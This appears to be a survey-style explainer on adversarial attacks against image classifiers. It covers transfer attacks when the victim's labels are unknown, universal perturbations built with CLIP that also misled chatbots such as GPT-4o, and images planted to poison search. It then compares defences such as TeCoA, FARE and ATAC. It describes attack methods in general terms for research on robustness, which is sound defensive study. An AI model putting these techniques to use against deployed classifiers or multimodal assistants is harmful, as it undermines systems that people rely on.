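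The attack succeeded less often when the label sets had fewer concepts in common. Across all the pairs that Inkawhich and colleagues tried, the feature attack reached its target an average of 33% of the time in the first test and 21% in the second. Success also depended heavily on the picture. Attacks from lizard to snake succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but 32% of clothing pictures.

If the attacker can query the victim model during the attack, they can start from the transferred perturbation and improve it. In eight of the pairs, the feature attack alone succeeded 43% of the time on average. Adding 500 queries per image raised the success rate to 68%, and adding 1,000 raised it to 82%. An attack that used only queries succeeded 11% of the time with 500 queries and 32% with 1,000.

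### Why strong correspondence is not enough

All the pairs in these tests had a high entry in the matrix, but the success rate in the first test ranged from 2.1% to 69.2%. The boat attack did not steer the victim toward the large-vehicle label at all. It caused errors on 59.9% of the images but made the victim classify only 2.1% of the images as large vehicles, compared with about 4.3% if the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels.

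The matrix describes how the victim classifies whole photographs, whereas an attack adds only faint patterns. The victim may label a photograph of a boat as a large vehicle because many things in it suggest one, or because the other labels fit even worse. The attack succeeds only if the patterns that the surrogate associates with boats are ones that the victim associates with large vehicles. In the first test, the surrogate also had a label for small vehicles, so it may have learned to recognise boats by patterns that road vehicles lack.

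Inkawhich and colleagues argue that strong correspondence is still necessary. If the victim model does not tend to classify real birds as large game animals, there is no reason to expect bird-like patterns to produce that label. This is plausible, but they did not test any weakly related pairs of classes.

The matrix depends mainly on the training data. Three victims with different designs, trained on the same classes, gave very similar matrices, presumably because they had learned similar patterns from the same images. An attacker who has worked out the correspondences therefore doesn't need to start again when the developer replaces the network. Many correspondences, such as lizard for snake or train for large vehicle, are easy to guess without querying the victim.

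The attack's success varies much more between networks than the matrix does. With turtle as the proxy, the feature attack made a ResNet-34 predict *crab* 10.8% of the time and a VGG-19 49.1% of the time, although both were trained on the same images.

### From objects to places

Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene, using surrogates trained on ImageNet, which shares only about ten labels with Places365. They chose 20 promising pairs from the correspondence matrix, eight with a shared label and twelve without.

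| Target in Places365 | Proxy in ImageNet | Shared label | Target reached, internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | Shoe shop | Yes | 80.8% |
| Fountain | Fountain | Yes | 71.4% |
| Barn | Barn | Yes | 20.9% |
| Campsite | Mountain tent | No | 59.5% |
| Bedchamber | Four-poster bed | No | 55.3% |
| Deep ocean | Coral reef | No | 37.3% |
| Hot spring | Geyser | No | 6.6% |

Attacks had an average success rate of 44% when both label sets contained the target label, and 26% for the other pairs. But a good proxy could work better than an exact match, as the campsite and the barn show. Because the researchers selected promising pairs, attacks on a target chosen at random from the 365 labels would probably succeed less often. To build the matrix, they also ran all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set through a Places365 network, and that many queries could get an attacker noticed.

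Causing any error was much easier than reaching the target. The feature attack caused an error on at least 75% of the images for every pair, including pairs for which it rarely reached the target.

### Untargeted attacks without any answers

An attacker who accepts any wrong answer doesn't need a proxy class, because disrupting whatever patterns the victim uses is enough. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator, a network that alters any image, to fool a surrogate. In their most demanding test, the surrogate was a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the victims were ImageNet classifiers. The table compares how often the victims' predictions changed when images were altered by a generator trained on comics and when they were altered by random noise of the same maximum size.

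| $\ell_\infty$ budget | VGG-19, noise | VGG-19, attack | ResNet-50, noise | ResNet-50, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 23.6% | 48.5% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| 16/255 | 33.8% | 67.8% | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| 32/255 | 61.1% | 87.9% | 47.2% | 71.9% |

A network that has never seen an everyday object can therefore help to fool one that recognises a thousand kinds of object. However, the noise figures show that some of the answers could be changed without any knowledge. The paper's headline success rate of about 99% is for a much easier case, in which the generator was trained on paintings, comics or medical images but the surrogate was itself an ImageNet classifier.

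Later work trained attacks on ImageNet and used them against classifiers for other tasks. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a generator to disrupt low-level features, which classifiers for different tasks are more likely to share. The generator outperformed earlier methods by up to 26% on average on datasets with fine-grained labels. The attack in *NAT* (2025) cut the average accuracy of classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types from 90.8% to 40.9%, compared with 50.9% for the 2022 method. When the attacker could try ten alterations of each image, accuracy fell to 18.0%.

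The surrogate can be trained without labels. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) attacks the features of networks that learned from unlabelled images, and reports strong transfer to datasets with both coarse and fine labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, the 2022 method did better with a VGG-19 surrogate, probably because its design was similar to the victims', which can matter more to an attack's success than how general the surrogate's features are.

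### Targeted attacks without any answers

It is much harder to choose which wrong answer a classifier gives without a matrix to consult. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) specify the target class with an example image instead of a label. Their generator takes this image and the photograph to be altered, and changes the photograph so that its features in the surrogate's middle layers resemble those of the example. They trained the generator only on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

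Against classifiers for birds, aircraft and cars, the attack reached its target between 5% and 21% of the time, depending on the surrogate and the victim. An earlier method that describes the target in words succeeded less than 2% of the time. The new attack was hardly useful on datasets with ten labels, succeeding at most 13.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% on STL-10. Picking a label at random would be right 10% of the time on both datasets.

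Gonçalves and colleagues criticise earlier studies that claimed their targeted attacks worked across datasets. In those studies, the generator was trained on images from other datasets, but the surrogate was trained on the victim's own dataset, so information about the supposedly unknown labels leaked into the attack.

An attacker who knows the victim's label list can also use a general image–text model such as CLIP as a surrogate, without any of the victim's data. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses this method to find a single perturbation that pushes every image towards one target class. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 with *ship* as the target and 69.7% of the time on ImageNet with *hen*, without querying the victims.

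These rates depend on a large perturbation budget of 32/255, twice the 16/255 that is common in tests of transfer attacks. At 16/255, success fell to 71.1% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet. Success also depends on the target class. On ImageNet, attacks targeting *Labrador retriever* succeeded only 23.0% of the time even with the larger budget. Using CLIP as the surrogate is not enough to reach high success rates, since three earlier attacks that did so averaged at most 28.2%.

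The same perturbation also affected chatbots, which have no fixed label list. At a perturbation size of 16/255, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described only a hen for 52% of 100 altered photographs, GPT-4 for 34% and GPT-4o for 16%. The paper's higher figures, up to 80%, include answers that mentioned both the hen and what the picture really showed. Newer models have since replaced all three chatbots.

### How much a secret label set protects

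Keeping a classifier's labels secret gives almost no protection against untargeted attacks. The attacks trained on X-rays or on ImageNet did not use the victim's labels. The attempt to get photographs classified as large vehicles by using boats failed, but it still caused errors on most of the photographs. An attacker who doesn't know the labels has less control over which error the classifier makes, and may find it harder to predict how often the attack will work.

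**Targeted attacks using the victim classifier's answers.** Keeping the label list secret achieves little if the classifier's answers reveal the labels one by one. Replacing the label names with codes would not prevent an attacker from building a correspondence matrix, because the matrix only records which answers go with which images. Limiting the number of queries is more useful, though an attacker could still guess proxies correctly by luck.

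**Targeted attacks through an image–text model.** Keeping the label set secret matters most for these attacks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* repeated its attack using only the target class's name. The table shows average success rates across four network families, with a perturbation limit of 32/255.

| Dataset | Labels | Full list known | Only the target known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.7% | 75.3% |
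| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.8% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73.0% | 18.8% |

Knowing the other labels helps the attacker because the victim classifier picks the label with the highest score. A perturbation that makes a picture more like a hen may also make it more like a partridge, and the attacker can deliberately lower the score for *partridge* only if they know it is a possible label. ImageNet has many similar classes like these, which may be why keeping the labels secret made the largest difference there.

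This protection is easy to lose because the attacker doesn't need the exact label names. Replacing them with vaguer or wordier ones, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered the attack's success rate by at most five percentage points, and adding 1,000 irrelevant labels to the list hardly changed it. In both cases the attacker still had a version of every real label, so the tests don't show how well a list made up entirely of guesses would work. Rough guesses might work well enough against a classifier of everyday objects, but less well against one with specialised or private categories.

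**Targeted attacks with example pictures.** Hiding the class names doesn't protect a classifier if the attacker can describe the classes with pictures. Gonçalves and colleagues' attack needs only one picture of the target, though its success rate is low. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* can also use pictures. On a set of 83 celebrities, whose names give CLIP little information about their faces, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with four photographs of each person. That version still requires the attacker to know which people the classifier recognises.

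Adversarial training is a better defence than keeping the label set secret, where the two can be compared. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew only the target class's name still succeeded against ordinary networks about three quarters of the time. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports that an attacker who knew every class name succeeded only 15% to 30% of the time against 13 defended models, nearly all of which relied on adversarial training.

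## Classifiers whose labels are chosen at run time

Most classifiers have a fixed label set once training ends. A zero-shot classifier such as CLIP gets its labels from the user, who can change the decision regions at any time by typing a different list. Anyone defending such a model therefore doesn't know in advance which wrong labels an attacker could make it output.

### How CLIP picks a label

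CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pulled the embedding of each image towards that of its caption and pushed it away from those of other captions. To classify an image, the user puts every label into a template such as "a photo of a dog", which gives the texts $t_1, \dots, t_K$, and CLIP returns the label whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

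$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If $z$ is the image embedding and $u_k$ is the text embedding of label $k$, both scaled to length 1, the cosine is $z \cdot u_k$. CLIP is therefore a linear classifier on top of an image encoder, with the text embeddings as its weights. The distance to the point where another label scores higher is again the current label's lead divided by the length of the difference between the two labels' weights, but it is now a distance between embeddings. How much the pixels must change to move the embedding that far depends on the image encoder.

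Suppose a user gives CLIP a photograph of a cat and the labels *cat*, *dog* and *truck*. The table gives invented similarities for these labels and for two others the user might add.

| Label | Similarity to the photograph | Length of difference from *cat* | Distance at which it overtakes *cat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.27 | – | – |
| Dog | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Truck | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Lynx (added) | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
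| Kitty (added) | 0.28 | 0.20 | already ahead |

With the original list, the answer is *cat* and the minimum distortion for a successful attack is 0.11. Adding *lynx* leaves the answer unchanged but reduces the minimum distortion to 0.025, less than a quarter of the original value. Adding *kitty* changes the answer without any attack, so the minimum distortion is zero if the user counts *kitty* as wrong. If the user counts it as right, the attacker has to make *dog* outrank both *cat* and *kitty*. The text embeddings for *kitty* and *dog* are 0.49 apart in this example, so the attack requires a distortion of at least 0.12, slightly more than with the original list.

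CLIP needs no retraining when the label list changes, so the scores for existing labels stay the same. If every added label is wrong for every test image, a longer list can lower clean and robust accuracy but cannot raise them.

Real leads are even narrower than the invented ones. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) found an average similarity of 0.26 between CIFAR-100 photographs and their correct labels, and a median lead over the best wrong label of only 0.005. CLIP labelled 81.2% of the insect photographs correctly when given just the five insect names in CIFAR-100, but only 57.0% when the other 95 names were added. Accuracy on flower photographs fell by only about half a percentage point in the same test.

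Ren and colleagues also searched a dictionary of nouns for those that most reduced accuracy when added to the list of labels. Adding three of them (*bitmap*, *automobile insurance* and *equidae*, the horse family) cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 52.7 percentage points. Someone who can add labels to the list can therefore greatly reduce accuracy without changing any images.

### Fort's experiments in 2021

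In January 2021, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* tested CLIP on CIFAR-10 with the ten class names as labels. CLIP classified 87.4% of the test photographs correctly without training on the dataset. Fort then attacked it like any other classifier, by picking a wrong label and changing the pixels in the direction that raised that label's probability. Fewer than 100 steps typically raised the probability above 90%, and the altered photographs still looked much like the originals.

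The attacks also worked with labels that Fort had not used to make them. He altered a photograph of an airplane so that CLIP classified it as *frog*. When he replaced the class names with synonyms, CLIP classified it as *toad*. He altered another airplane photograph towards *deer*, and CLIP matched it more closely to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers" than to "vehicle that flies in the air". The attacks transferred much less well to descriptions like these than to synonyms, and Fort gave examples rather than success rates.

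Fort took this as evidence that the altered image resembles the broad concept to the network, and that the attack does not exploit a brittle quirk. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because an image has the same embedding whatever labels the user types. *Frog* and *toad* presumably have similar text embeddings, so an image close to one will usually be close to the other, even if the attack exploits a quirk of the image encoder. Ruling out such a quirk would take a second image encoder, as in the test that Crawford and colleagues later devised.

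CLIP can also read text in images, and in March 2021 OpenAI showed that a handwritten note stuck on an object could make CLIP label the object as whatever was written on it. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding the correct names raised accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 87.4% to 100%, but the photographs were as easy to attack as before. When the pasted name was wrong, small pixel changes could make CLIP choose a third class that matched neither the name nor the picture.

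The attack in Fort's example was hardly weaker when the attacker could change only the area outside the sticker. It often failed when the attacker could change only the sticker itself, possibly because the sticker covers so little of the image.

### One image for many texts

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made single images that match many texts at once. For a set of texts $C$, they searched for the image whose worst match is as good as possible:

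$$\max_x \min_{c \in C} \cos(\phi(x), \psi(c))$$

The first test used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. Each painting had a similarity of about 0.3 to its own title. An unrecognisable image made from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten. A second image, made by changing each pixel value in an ordinary photograph by at most 15 brightness steps, scored between 0.45 and 0.49. A third, made without access to the model's weights, scored between 0.32 and 0.38.

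Such images are possible because CLIP never aligns photographs closely with their captions, a mismatch called the modality gap. The text embeddings are closer to one another than to any photograph, which leaves room for an unnatural image to do better. If $n$ text embeddings all have a cosine of $c$ with one another, their average direction has a cosine with each of them of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

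For ten texts and $c = 0.5$, this is 0.74. An image whose embedding points even roughly in that direction scores higher than every real photograph on every text.

Freiberger and colleagues made a single image to match 25 random ImageNet labels, and it matched them better than 99.9% of the real validation photographs of the same classes did. On the other 975 labels, which it was not made to match, it still beat 87.3% of the photographs on average. The main danger is to image search. A classifier would give the image only one label, but a search engine compares images for each search text, so a single planted image could come first for many different searches.

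Moving the image and text embeddings closer together cut the attack's success rate on the 25 labels from 99.9% to 3.2%. But a new image that Freiberger and colleagues made to attack the corrected model scored higher than 63.2% of the photographs.

### Training a defence with or without labels

Adversarial training normally needs a set of labels to attack, but the developer of a zero-shot classifier doesn't know which labels users will choose. A method called TeCoA uses the 1,000 ImageNet labels instead. It continues to train CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs, so that each photograph matches the text for its correct label better than it matches the other 999 texts.

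Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, argue that this distorts the embedding for everything outside ImageNet. The loss depends only on how images compare with those 1,000 texts, so training can discard whatever separates one car model from another. Their own method, FARE, uses ImageNet photographs but no labels or text. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image $z$ the same embedding that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave the unaltered image $x$:

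$$\min_\phi \sum_x \; \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The table compares the methods on ImageNet and on 13 datasets that neither method used for this training. The number after each method is the $\ell_\infty$ budget during training.

| Model | ImageNet clean | ImageNet, attack of 4/255 | Unseen datasets clean | Unseen, attack of 2/255 | Unseen, attack of 4/255 |
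|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

If the user's labels are ImageNet's, training on them is clearly better, and with the smaller training budget it even raises clean accuracy above the original model's. On the unseen datasets, the label-free method keeps about seven more points of clean accuracy and, with the larger training budget, has slightly higher robust accuracy.

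That last advantage comes entirely from higher clean accuracy. Going by the averages, an attack of 4/255 succeeds on 47% of the images that the FARE model classifies correctly and on 41% of those that the TeCoA model classifies correctly. Training with ImageNet labels therefore produces resistance to attack that carries over to other labels, but it also leads to more errors on ordinary images.

The averages don't show how much the results differ between datasets. On car models, the original CLIP is right 77.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for FARE with the larger budget and 37.9% for TeCoA. On satellite images, accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3% for FARE and 22.5% for TeCoA. FARE trains without labels, but its results still depend on its training images, which come from ImageNet and look little like satellite images.

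FARE trains without labels, and its main attraction is that it covers every possible label at once. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if the embedding moves by some fraction of its length, its similarity to any text changes by at most twice that fraction. How well this protects an answer still depends on the user's list of labels. Suppose an attack can move the embedding of the cat photograph by at most 1% of its length. No similarity can then change by more than 0.02, so *cat* stays ahead of *dog*, which starts 0.05 behind. But *lynx* starts only 0.01 behind, so the guarantee fails once the user adds it.

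### Training on richer descriptions

An attack aimed at a single text per class may also be too narrow. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked photographs of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. This similarity fell for every image. They then measured each image's similarity to descriptions written by a language model, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. Similarity to the descriptions fell for only 64.8% of the images, and for 28.6% when they compared the descriptions with separate patches of each image. Some attacked images matched the descriptions better than the originals did.

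These percentages suggest that many of the attacks used in training exploit the wording of one template. Fort had seen a milder form of this effect, in which his attacks carried over better to synonyms than to descriptions. The percentages are not attack success rates, because the classifier's answer depends on how the correct label compares with the other labels.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained against attacks on several descriptions at once. A language model writes descriptions of each class, a filter keeps the five closest to the class name, and the attack lowers the image's average cosine similarity to them. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, this average equals the dot product of the image embedding and the mean of the five text embeddings. The attack still has a single target per class, but that target depends less on the wording of any one description.

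The table shows averages over 15 unseen datasets after training on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with an attack budget of 1/255. The TGA-ZSR method gives the fairest comparison because Zhang and colleagues built on it.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 23.6% |
| FARE | 58.7% | 17.9% | not reported |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 28.9% |
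| With several descriptions | 55.3% | 35.4% | 30.1% |

The descriptions add 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. FARE does much worse than TeCoA under attack here, unlike in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, which used a larger model, the full ImageNet and larger budgets. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the change. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) goes further by replacing the class labels in training with a detailed caption for each image.

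No single choice of training labels is clearly best. A developer who knows that users will mostly ask about everyday objects can train on labels for those objects. If the labels could be anything, label-free training reduces ordinary accuracy the least, and varied descriptions seem better than a single template.

### Defences at the moment of use

Several recent methods defend CLIP without retraining it, by trying to undo the attack when an image arrives. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that slight random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of an ordinary one. When their defence detects this unusual stability, it alters the image again, within a budget of 4/255, to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was. The defence needs no labels. Average accuracy on 16 datasets under an attack of 1/255 rose from 2.7%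 to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, instead edit one layer of the image encoder. They find a direction $t$ in which attacks shift the layer's input but ordinary images hardly vary, and add a term to the layer's weights $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^\top}{\lVert t \rVert_2^2}$$

Any part of the input that lies along $t$ now adds to the output along a chosen direction $y$. The defence treats an image with a large value along $y$ as suspicious and corrects it. Average accuracy over 16 datasets under an attack of 1/255 rose from 1.0% to 52.3%.

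Figures like these can depend on what the attacker knows and how strong the attack is. Xing and colleagues assumed in their main tests that the attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which reports a gain of 52.4 points, made the same assumption. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that the accuracy of existing defences of this kind drops sharply as the attack budget grows.

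*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tests a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it and one who does. The defence flips and rotates the image and records how each change shifts the embedding. On an attacked image, the shifts point in similar directions, and the defence uses their average to correct the embedding. Against the unaware attacker, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy averaged 80.9% across 13 datasets, well above the 62.6% that CLIP achieves on unaltered images.

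A defended model should not perform better under attack than when it is not attacked. Su and Balogh explain that this can happen because an ordinary untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the true label, so reversing the push leads back to that label. They tested this explanation on six datasets with attacks that use the true label less or not at all.

| Attack, budget of 4/255 | Undefended CLIP | With ATAC |
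|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the true label | 0.03% | 81.4% |
| The same, stopped at the first error | 0.03% | 54.1% |
| PGD towards a wrong label | below 1% | 35.4% |
| PGD away from the original embedding, without labels | 10.0% | 37.5% |

When the attacker knew about the defence and attacked the whole system, ATAC's accuracy on another selection of six datasets fell from about 80% to 8%. The accuracy of the defence by Xing and colleagues fell from 16% to 1% on the same datasets.

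For comparison, a small CLIP model trained with TeCoA on Tiny-ImageNet averaged about 7% accuracy on those six datasets under ordinary PGD. ATAC was therefore about as robust in its worst case, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 57% compared with 33%. But a better attack on ATAC may exist, and the larger models trained by Schlarmann and colleagues kept about 32% accuracy on their 13 unseen datasets at the same attack budget. The attacker in the tests of those larger models had full knowledge of the model, which had no separate defence to discover.

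### What the label list still gives an attacker

An attacker can remove most of an undefended CLIP's accuracy without knowing the list of labels. CLIP's clean accuracy on the six datasets in the table above is about 61%. The attack without labels reduced it to 10%, and using the true label reduced it to nearly zero. The attack without labels only moves the image's embedding away from its original position, so one altered image can cause errors under many different lists, including lists that users write later.

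The list of labels matters more to an attacker who wants a particular answer, as it did when CLIP served as a surrogate, because the target label has to score higher than every other label. An attacker who can make only small changes can also use the list to choose a target within reach. In the worked example, an attacker who can move the embedding by 0.05 can't change the answer from *cat* to *dog*, but can change it to *lynx* if that label is on the list.

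The usual test of a zero-shot defence gives the attacker this advantage. In Zhang and colleagues' formal setting, the attacker knows the task's labels, while the developer has to train the defence without them. The user, who also knows the labels, can at least leave out similar labels that the application doesn't need. Removing *lynx* makes the easiest attack on the cat photograph more than four times as hard, but CLIP will then mislabel every photograph of a lynx.
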